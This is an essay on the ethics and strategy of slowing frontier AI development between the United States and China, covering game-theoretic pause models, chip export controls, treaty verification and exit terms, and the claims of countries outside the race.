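Let *s* be the chance that a racer's victory is safe, here 0.85, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measure how much racing helps against a state that pauses. If its rival pauses, the Frontrunner prefers to pause too when

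*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it prefers to pause only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For the Laggard, *P* replaces 1 − *P* in both formulas.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1, each state will join a pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Neither will pause alone unless it is 8.9 times as bad. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, both states pause, which they call Safe Harmony.

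Their fourth case, Subversion, matters most for fairness. Suppose the Frontrunner's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning, and *C* is 2. The Frontrunner will then pause even if its rival races. But the Laggard will join a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, so it races in the hope of overtaking. Two equal states facing the same danger could have paused together. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, which complicates any plan to widen the American lead first and negotiate afterwards. In this example the Laggard would pause if *W* fell to about 0.65, meaning that the loser could count on roughly a third of the value of winning.

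The 15 per cent figure is a judgment based on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of some 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The states choose only once and can only race or pause. They agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, know exactly how far ahead or behind they are, and each act as a single decision-maker, without elections or lobbies. The race ends when one of them succeeds. There are no other competitors, although earlier research suggests that more would make a pause harder.

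The model also leaves out the harms of delay, such as deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented, so it makes pausing look less harmful than it is. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

The mathematics supports the modest conclusion that a pause need not be against a state's interests, but the paper's claim that the world is moving towards one has weaker support. Roussel and colleagues cite American opinion polls from 2023, an international declaration on AI safety that year, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment suggests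 the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk.

China's rejection of Amodei's essay does not prove that it would race regardless of what the United States did. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China has rejected the essay's description of the danger and might respond differently to an offer that treated American progress as equally dangerous.

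### How much the United States would lose by slowing alone

In the invented game, a country that slows alone gets the worst result. That may be too pessimistic for the United States in 2026. ChinaTalk examined how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI and concluded that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. ChinaTalk reports estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead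 by about 6.5 months, or half.

ChinaTalk suspects that China gains even more than this from following. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and already knows which ideas work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow.

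Compute also matters less than one might infer from the sixteenfold ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds about three and a quarter months. American companies that gave up half of their frontier training compute would therefore lose about three and a quarter months of their expected lead, rather than half of it.

Suppose that over one year American models advance by six months less than planned. If Chinese progress didn't change, the gap would shrink from seven months to one. If Chinese models slowed by the same six months because they had nothing new to learn from, the gap would stay at seven. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to erase a sizable part of the American lead, and longer delays before release to leave it roughly intact.

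These estimates are often repeated, but the agreement among articles is weak evidence that they are right, because the articles may not be independent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a gap of six and a half months and a sixteenfold advantage in compute, but these may not be new measurements. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the gap could almost double without distillation. That estimate comes from Saif Khan, who has also written about pacing for IFP.

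The size of the gap also depends on what people measure. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, while ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American companies often delay releasing their best models. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, then probably China's most capable model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

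The figure for distillation is the most uncertain. IFP had little direct evidence and relied on results such as DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on the outputs of its best model. In one case, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence for an estimate, in months, of its effect at the frontier.

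Conditions are also changing quickly. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find workarounds. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that an American rule in force since 19 November restricts the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. One source said the rule could delay the Chinese company Zhipu's next flagship model until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. A wider gap would give the United States more room to slow down, but an American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese companies if they no longer learned much from American models. The gap might narrow again if Huawei's chips prove good enough for long training runs, which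 the consultant Paul Triolo expects to become clear in 2027.

The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China, but not to support a stop of a year or more. The United States, as the leader, could therefore slow down first for a few months at a tolerable risk, whereas China would fall further behind if it slowed alone. This gives the United States more reason than China to go first. A short American slowdown is also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, and China would owe little in return if the American lead remained intact.

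A leading nation that wants a bigger lead before it slows should say how big. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can block restraint permanently, because fear of China persists whatever the measured gap. A nation that doesn't specify the lead it wants cannot claim that its willingness to slow is conditional, because nobody could tell whether the condition was met.

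### Does inspection burden both sides equally?

Fear that a rival will cheat is a weaker excuse for rejecting restraint if each country can check on the other. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to develop verification technology for parties that distrust each other. They also propose that no policy should systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A treaty without verification does this, because a country that complies falls behind one that cheats.

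Identical inspection rules can be unfair when one country has much more compute than the other. Suppose country A has 160 units of compute for all purposes, country B has 10, and a treaty lets each use 5 units for frontier training. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of the compute in each country, A could hide 3.2 units, enough to secretly exceed its training limit by 64 per cent, while B could hide only 0.2 units, enough to exceed its limit by 4 per cent. To give B the same assurance that A has, A would have to accept much closer inspection than B, with about 99.9 per cent of its compute accounted for.

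Equal openness, however, can require the more secretive country to reveal more. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's reconnaissance planes. The terms were the same for both countries, but Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about America from its newspapers and maps, while the Americans knew little about Soviet bases. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the offer as spying. China might similarly give up more than the United States by admitting inspectors, since American companies already publish much about their models and answer to journalists, courts and Congress. A weaker country may also rely on secrecy for its defence, because an inspector's list of data centres could be used as a list of targets.

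American companies have more to lose from inspections. If inspectors learned how the best models work, China would gain more from that knowledge than the United States would gain in return. But if the treaty relied on monitoring devices built into chips, China would have to trust hardware designed by American companies. China has already shown distrust of such hardware. In 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market.

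Negotiators have handled similar problems before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. For AI, teams from both countries could jointly design the monitoring devices and test them at the leader's data centres first. The aim should be equal assurance, meaning that each side could detect dangerous cheating by the other in time to respond. If this required one country to accept much closer inspection, that country could fairly claim financial help with the cost and strict limits on what inspectors could take away.

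### Ending the agreement

A country will restrain itself more readily if it knows how the restraint can end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

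Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap mainly by how accurately they track the danger. The secondary criteria are how much freedom the conditions leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed end date is easy to verify but ignores whether AI has become safe. A period without AI accidents seems to be better evidence of safety, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts disagree about what progress would be enough.

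The proposal therefore puts off that decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would need to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a state outside the treaty building a data centre big enough to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of such a data centre has taken about that long.

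Leaving decisions to both parties is fairer than letting the leader decide when AI is safe. But the fallback favours whichever party fears a renewed race less. If the parties had not agreed on new conditions by year five, A could demand terms that suited it in exchange for the two-year extension, knowing that B had more to lose if the cap expired.

An equal notice period would also protect B less than A. On the day a withdrawal took effect, A could move many of its 160 units from serving customers to frontier training, while B would have only 10 to move. Four months would give B little time to catch up. The treaty could instead raise the cap in steps after anyone withdrew, or require longer notice from the country with more compute. A might refuse longer notice if it feared a newcomer outside the treaty, but raising the cap in steps would still let it respond. If a country left because its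 rival had cheated, it should have to publish its evidence and suspend only enough of its own restraint to match the violation. The rival could then return to compliance without both countries having to start again.

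## Slowing a rival without its consent

A treaty requires a rival's consent, but a country can slow a rival without it by restricting access to something the rival needs. The United States does this to China through export controls on AI chips. The controls hold back Chinese developers, who never agreed to them, and leave American developers free to continue. The controls therefore need a stronger justification than a treaty that binds both sides.

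### What the controls cover in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips may go to China. It used to presume that it would refuse any application to export advanced chips there. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an older model, but kept it for more powerful chips. To export the less powerful chips, a seller must show that it will ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers, and that the sales will not delay any American order. BIS presented the change as consistent with the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority".

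Chinese companies could still rent powerful chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a second rule, effective 19 November, to close this loophole. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

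Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

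### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, which the paper favors, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the second, those gaps remain, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

1. Whichever country leads in AI will shape the rules by which everyone else uses it.
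2. An authoritarian leader would threaten the basic rights of people in many countries.
3. Denying China chips keeps democracies in the lead.
4. The harm this does is proportionate to the danger it prevents.
5. Democracies may therefore deny China chips.

Anthropic does not argue for the fourth premise directly, though it says it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. The conclusion depends on that premise, because a policy can work and still do too much harm.

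Anthropic also connects the lead with safety because it expects companies in a close race to release models sooner and take fewer precautions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a similar link in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, which is a good reason to examine its premises but is not evidence against them.

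### Leading in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that "lead" has no clear meaning. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with higher benchmark scores still needs minerals, energy, factories and trained crews to build and use drones. Bauschard thinks specific advantages matter, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can neither detect nor recover from.

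A country can write the rules for a technology without leading in it. The European Union has few of the world's largest internet companies, yet firms far outside Europe follow its data protection law because they want European customers.

Anthropic accepts that having the best model is not enough. It names three other areas of competition, including how widely a country uses AI and how much of the world buys AI from it, but expects the best models to drive most of the rest. It also argues that a country with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and extend its lead, especially once AI does much of the research. If Anthropic is right, even a modest lead could become decisive and very hard to reverse. Other countries would then have more to fear from the leading country, even if it were a democracy.

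### Power over people who cannot vote

Anthropic fears an authoritarian leader mainly because dictators have always needed many people to watch and arrest the rest, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and says China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere.

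The police systems in Xinjiang are good evidence of how the Chinese government might use AI, but they are years old, and a government does not need the world's best AI to repress its own people. Chip controls may make repression more expensive, but they cannot remove the systems the police already have. The danger to other countries depends more on relative strength, because a government with much better weapons or cyber tools could coerce foreigners too.

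Foreigners might also have reason to fear a democratic leader. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit applied this idea to relations between states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). Cécile Laborde argued the same year, in "Republicanism and Global Justice", that powerful countries can also dominate weaker ones through the economic structures and rules they depend on.

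The November rule gives a small example. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS has now changed its position, so a Malaysian data centre with large Chinese customers needs permission to go on serving them from a government that Malaysians cannot vote out. The rule forbids sales that American chipmakers would like to make, and it restricts what foreign companies may do with chips they already own. It is therefore not a good defence to say that nobody dominates a customer by declining to sell to him, as it would be if the chipmakers themselves were declining.

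A better defence is that power is less dangerous in democratic hands. Courts, newspapers and elections restrain the American government to some extent, even in its treatment of foreigners, though they have often failed to. Rawls mentioned in *The Law of Peoples* that the United States had helped to overturn elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. Still, someone who had to choose between an American and a Chinese monopoly on very powerful AI could reasonably prefer the American one. Pettit objects that people should not have to live under either if both can be prevented.

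Under Pettit's theory, the Chinese government has little to complain about on its own behalf. Pettit mainly wanted to protect states that represent their people, and a government also dominates its citizens if they cannot remove it. But Chinese citizens would gain little if a foreign government had unchecked power over them as well.

### How the rival responds

The United States has restricted computer exports before. By 1987 the Reagan administration had spent years debating whether to let India buy an American supercomputer, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties with the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed the sale of a mid-range Cray. Two years later the Bush administration faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

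Besides using the Cray, India began building its own supercomputers, partly because of American restrictions. Its government founded a research centre for this purpose in 1988, and the centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. But the engineers built it from processors bought abroad, and India did not become a major chipmaker. A restriction can therefore push a country to develop its own technology without making it self-sufficient.

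The Cairo Review warns that the chip controls give China a reason to develop its own technology and might help it leapfrog ahead. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It also cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Those percentages show a widening gap, but the controls may still have sped up Chinese chipmaking. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share could fall from 4 to 2 per cent. The controls could hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether that trade-off favours the United States depends on how long it needs the lead.

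A faster response could be more dangerous. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma", in which each side arms for its own protection and so gives the other a reason to arm. Beijing may see chip controls as preparation for domination even if Washington sees them as a way to stay safe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, which they would not otherwise have considered, if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI using chips made there. The essay also counts China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric cars, as retaliation for the controls. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

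Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. It might once it existed, but the dangerous period is before then, when the follower can see the advantage coming and still has time to act. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make this point about both countries, since either might prefer a war now to a war later. Roussel and colleagues found in their model that a wider lead can also make a joint pause harder to agree on, because the follower then has more reason to gamble on overtaking.

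This assumes that Chinese leaders expect AI to be decisive. If they do not, they have little reason to attack anyone over it. But they are then probably not racing to build superintelligence either, so the United States has less need to stop them.

### Decent peoples and outlaw states

Defenders of the controls often justify them by noting that China is not a democracy. Rawls, whose law of peoples has a place for undemocratic societies, did not think a lack of democracy was enough to justify pressure. He distinguished several kinds of non-liberal society, three of which matter here.

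- A **decent people** is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults its members through the groups they belong to, though it may not hold free elections.
- An **outlaw state** refuses to follow the law of peoples. It is willing to go to war for its own advantage, or it violates human rights at home.
- A **benevolent absolutism** respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions.

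Rawls argues that liberal peoples must tolerate decent ones, which rules out economic sanctions intended to make them liberal. Toleration would not oblige anyone to sell a decent people weapons, so a narrow control on chips for military use might be acceptable. A control intended to keep the whole country behind would be much harder to defend. A benevolent absolutism is not a full member of Rawls's society of peoples, but it keeps the right to defend itself.

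Rawls allowed liberal and decent peoples to take much stronger measures against outlaw states than denying them chips. They may criticise these states in public, refuse them economic help and shut them out of mutually beneficial cooperation. In grave cases, they may even intervene by force to stop human rights violations.

China is hard to call decent in Rawls's sense. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects the finding. If the office is right, Rawls's theory would permit other countries to deny China chips that it might use for repression.

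But the American controls go beyond what this permission allows. Rawls wanted pressure on outlaw states to bring them, in the long run, to respect human rights and join the society of peoples, so an outlaw state can end the pressure by changing its conduct. BIS says it wants to maintain technological superiority. No change in Chinese conduct would satisfy that aim, because China would still be a rival even if it closed every camp in Xinjiang and held free elections.

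### Tests from the ethics of self-defence

Just war theory offers three tests for harming someone to prevent a threat: whether the target is liable to the harm, whether the harm is necessary, and whether it is proportionate. Philosophers developed these tests to judge killing. Refusing to sell chips is far less serious, so export controls should not need as much evidence as a war would. But the controls still burden people without their consent, so the same three tests apply.

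In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argued that people become liable to defensive harm if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. Chinese officials who use AI to persecute minorities plausibly meet this condition. A developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it might too. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, though the others may have run tests without publishing them. But a patient in Chengdu who waits longer for a better diagnosis because of a slowdown has done nothing to make herself liable, and she never had the chance to vote for another government.

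Defenders of chip controls can reply that the controls do not target the rival country's civilians. Just-war theory permits some unintended harm to innocent people if it is not excessive, and a hospital can use a modest model that anyone may download. This reply only partly succeeds, because running AI for hundreds of millions of people also takes a great many chips, as Anthropic itself says when it explains why compute matters.

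American developers pose a greater problem for defenders of the controls. If building very powerful AI before anyone can control it is an unjust threat, American companies are more responsible for it than Chinese ones. The United States could still argue that AI is especially dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government, but it could not justify the controls by the risk of people losing control of AI while its own companies raced ahead.

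**Necessity.** A harmful measure is unnecessary if a less harmful one would work as well. One alternative to refusing a sale is to sell something weaker, as the United States did when it sold India a less powerful Cray. The January rule similarly allows controlled sales of the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the rule by saying these sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If sales on those terms are safe, a complete ban on the H200 was not necessary. Anthropic would disagree, because it wants tighter controls.

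Goldstein and Salib propose a more ambitious alternative, a joint AI laboratory whose profits and control the United States and China would share equally. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would need to fear a sudden leap by the other. Each would still worry that the other secretly had a better system, so Goldstein and Salib suggest inspections like those of the New START nuclear treaty.

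A joint laboratory might make denial unnecessary if the aim is to keep China from dominating other countries, assuming that the inspections worked. If the aim is instead to keep the best AI from a government that would use it for repression, the laboratory would defeat that aim by giving the government access. Defenders of the controls usually give both reasons together, which makes it hard to test whether the controls are necessary for either.

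The threat is also still in the future. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger. He would allow a country to strike first only if the other side clearly intended to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Chip controls do not have to meet so strict a standard, and they are useless if a government imposes them only after its rival has the chips. But Walzer's main reason also applies to them. Rivals are always gaining or losing strength, so a government that may act against any gain will always have an excuse to act.

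**Proportionality** requires that a measure do more good than harm. Suppose that the controls reduce the chance of an authoritarian government dominating other countries from 10 to 5 per cent, but increase the chance of a war over Taiwan from 2 to 4 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the controls pass the test, because a 5-point reduction in one risk outweighs a 2-point increase in the other. If the war would be three times as bad, they fail, because the 2-point increase then counts as 6. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a small change in either estimate could reverse the result.

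The calculation also leaves out what Chinese people lose when AI arrives later. The Cairo Review complains that supporters of the controls almost never mention what advanced AI could do for Chinese health care or for climate science. Those benefits are less speculative than a war or a world dictatorship, and a proportionality test has to include them. They might not outweigh a real chance of domination by an authoritarian state, but Anthropic's paper does not make that comparison, so its fourth premise is unsupported.

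### Rights to development and to science

China's objections appeal more to sovereignty and development than to the tests for self-defence. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's promise to defend the country's "development interests". Several UN texts seem to support objections on these grounds.

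Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is, and its Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 15 does not bind the American government. Governments that ratify the covenant promise to fulfil its rights only gradually, as far as their resources allow. They disagree about how much it obliges them to help people in other countries.

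The UN General Assembly's Declaration on the Right to Development (1986) calls development an inalienable human right and gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. It passed by 146 votes to 1, with the United States voting against and eight states abstaining. Such resolutions express governments' views but do not create legal obligations by themselves.

None of these texts gives a country a right to buy particular chips or to catch up with its rival. The 1986 declaration describes the human person as the central subject of development, so it protects the patient in Chengdu better than it protects a laboratory trying to overtake OpenAI. In 1997 the committee that monitors the 1966 covenant reasoned similarly about economic sanctions. It held that people do not forfeit their basic economic and social rights because their leaders have broken international rules, and that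 whoever imposes sanctions must take those rights into account. The committee's view is not binding either, but anyone who thinks people should not suffer for a government they never chose will find it hard to reject. It supports exemptions for medicine and other basic needs more clearly than it supports an end to the controls.

### Making an imposed slowdown less unfair

The most useful change would be for the leading country to slow down too. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and tighter controls set China back by 12 months, widening the gap to 19. If American companies then spend 12 months on safety work instead of more powerful models, the gap returns to seven months, and both countries have slowed by a year. China would still object that nobody asked it, but it would be no further behind than before, and people in both countries would be safer. If American companies use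 the 12 months to race ahead, China alone bears the burden, and the danger of losing control of AI may not fall at all. A government that says it needs a lead to slow down should therefore commit in advance to using the lead for that purpose.

The United States should also say when the controls will end. China could wait out a fixed date while building its own chips, but tying the end to China's conduct would avoid this. The United States could promise to relax the controls if China accepted inspections of its largest data centres and a limit on frontier training, and could offer to accept the same inspections and limit itself. The controls would then resemble a temporary measure against a rival that had not yet agreed to fair terms. If China refused those terms, it would be partly responsible for the remaining controls.

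The Cairo Review recommends restricting only technologies that are truly strategic, and auditing whether the controls achieve their purpose or merely protect American industry. An audit would be more convincing if people outside the American government carried it out. People affected by the controls also need a way to object. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster. If BIS heard from foreign data centres and their customers, and answered them, before a rule took effect, American power over them would be a little less arbitrary, though they would still have no vote.

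The United States could license chips for hospitals and share medical discoveries made with its own AI to reduce the harm to people who are not responsible for the danger. This would be easier for Americans to accept than giving China more training compute, and it would address ordinary Chinese people's strongest complaint.

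## Countries outside the race

The American rule of November 2026 restricts data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which have no part in the contest between the United States and China. A treaty between the two rivals could also harm such countries, even if both rivals thought its terms fair, because each would bargain over its own losses and no one would represent other countries in the negotiations.

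Suppose a third country, C, is watching the invented race between A and B, which carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. C builds no frontier AI. It would get 20 points from cheap foreign AI if the race ended well, and would lose 100 in a catastrophe, as A and B would. From the race it can expect

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4,

so C would be better off if nobody had started. A slowdown that cut the risk to 5 per cent would also delay C's benefits, reducing them to 16 points, but C would still gain a great deal:

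0.95 × 16 − 0.05 × 100 = 10.2.

Now suppose A and B also agree to stop releasing free models and to charge C more for access, which takes 13 of C's 16 points. C can then expect 0.95 × 3 − 5 = −2.15, slightly better than in the race. A and B have about 12 more points to divide. If they split them equally, neither can complain about the other, and the treaty still passes Posner and Weisbach's test that every state must gain, even though part of A and B's gain comes at C's expense.

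Outside countries get cheap AI partly because American and Chinese companies compete for customers. According to The Brussels Times, the Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.14 for a small model to read a million tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. If a treaty restricted free models because they were dangerous, prices would probably rise even if nobody intended it.

### Comment from Europe, India and elsewhere

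European leaders mostly liked the idea of pacing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed it on 16 September 2026, and eight EU members backed a call at the UN to control frontier models. The Brussels Times complained that this support had no effect on the Trump–Xi summit and that Europe had "no seat at the AI table", although its AI Act already provides for the model evaluations and incident reports that Amodei wants.

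Indian commentators were more worried about any slowdown at all. According to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, officials saw "no reason" to pause Indian research because India is not at the frontier. Ravi Venkatesan, who runs an Indian policy institute, told CNA that the risk for most Indian workers was "too little diffusion, not too much". He added that Indian restraint would not stop foreign companies from selling AI in India.

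These are good reasons for India not to slow its own adoption of AI, but Amodei had asked for slower development at the frontier. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* addresses that more directly. It predicts that an American slowdown would have little immediate effect on India unless it led to restrictions on access to AI. Such restrictions could affect many people in India, where about 100 million of OpenAI's users live, according to ORF Middle East.

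Pakistan supported pacing but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. The Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) adds that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's UN debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier.

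### Everyone affected, or everyone bound?

A maxim of Roman law holds that what touches all must have the approval of all. Political theorists call the modern version the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) similarly argues that developing countries should have an equal seat in AI governance because they will feel the effects of systems they did not build.

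The main difficulty is deciding who counts as affected, and how much. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. A deeper problem, which Robert Goodin identified in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), is that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, so nobody can use the result to choose the voters. He concluded that the voters must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

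In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Under an AI treaty, a country's share of power would therefore vary from one decision to another. An Indian has as much to lose from a catastrophe as an American, so India, with over four times as many people as the United States, should have over four times as much say in how much risk the world accepts. But Americans and Chinese have far more at stake in how inspectors behave inside their data centres, so they should have most of the say about that.

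Nancy Fraser rejected the all-affected principle in *Scales of Justice* (2008) because everything affects everyone to some degree. She preferred the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those subject to a structure of rules, and so to far fewer people. Under this principle, a Kenyan would have no claim to a say in a treaty that bound only American and Chinese developers, even if the treaty delayed a malaria vaccine by three years.

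The list of participating countries would probably grow. A cap on two countries is of little use if a third can overtake them, so the United States and China would soon want to limit large data centres in places such as France and the United Arab Emirates. Once subject to the rules, those countries could demand a vote. Chad, which has no such data centres, might never qualify for one, even though a catastrophe would affect it as surely as it would affect France.

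The all-subjected principle is therefore a sensible guide to who should vote on detailed rules, but a poor guide to how much danger is acceptable. On that question, outside countries need at least a hearing, a published answer, and some joint power to reject terms that harm them. Developing countries have this kind of power on the committee that runs the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, but most have no similar power over AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN report which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives from outside the UN.

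Kenya had no say in the AI race, so its exclusion from a treaty is a reason to open the treaty rather than to prefer the race. If the danger were urgent, the two rivals could fairly stop first and bring in other countries within a fixed time.

### What could the leading countries share?

Benefit sharing means giving countries access to AI systems, compute or income from AI that they did not produce. Dennis and colleagues group the options into development resources, access to finished systems, and money. The table lists skills separately from other resources and adds a question that matters to countries that come to depend on shared benefits.

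| What is shared | Examples | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Lower prices in poor countries, free downloads | Yes for online services, no for downloads |
| Compute | Credits for cloud computing, a common pool of chips | Yes for credits, hardly for donated chips |
| Income | Cash payments, a global fund | Only future payments |
| Skills | Training centres, university partnerships | No, but graduates may emigrate |

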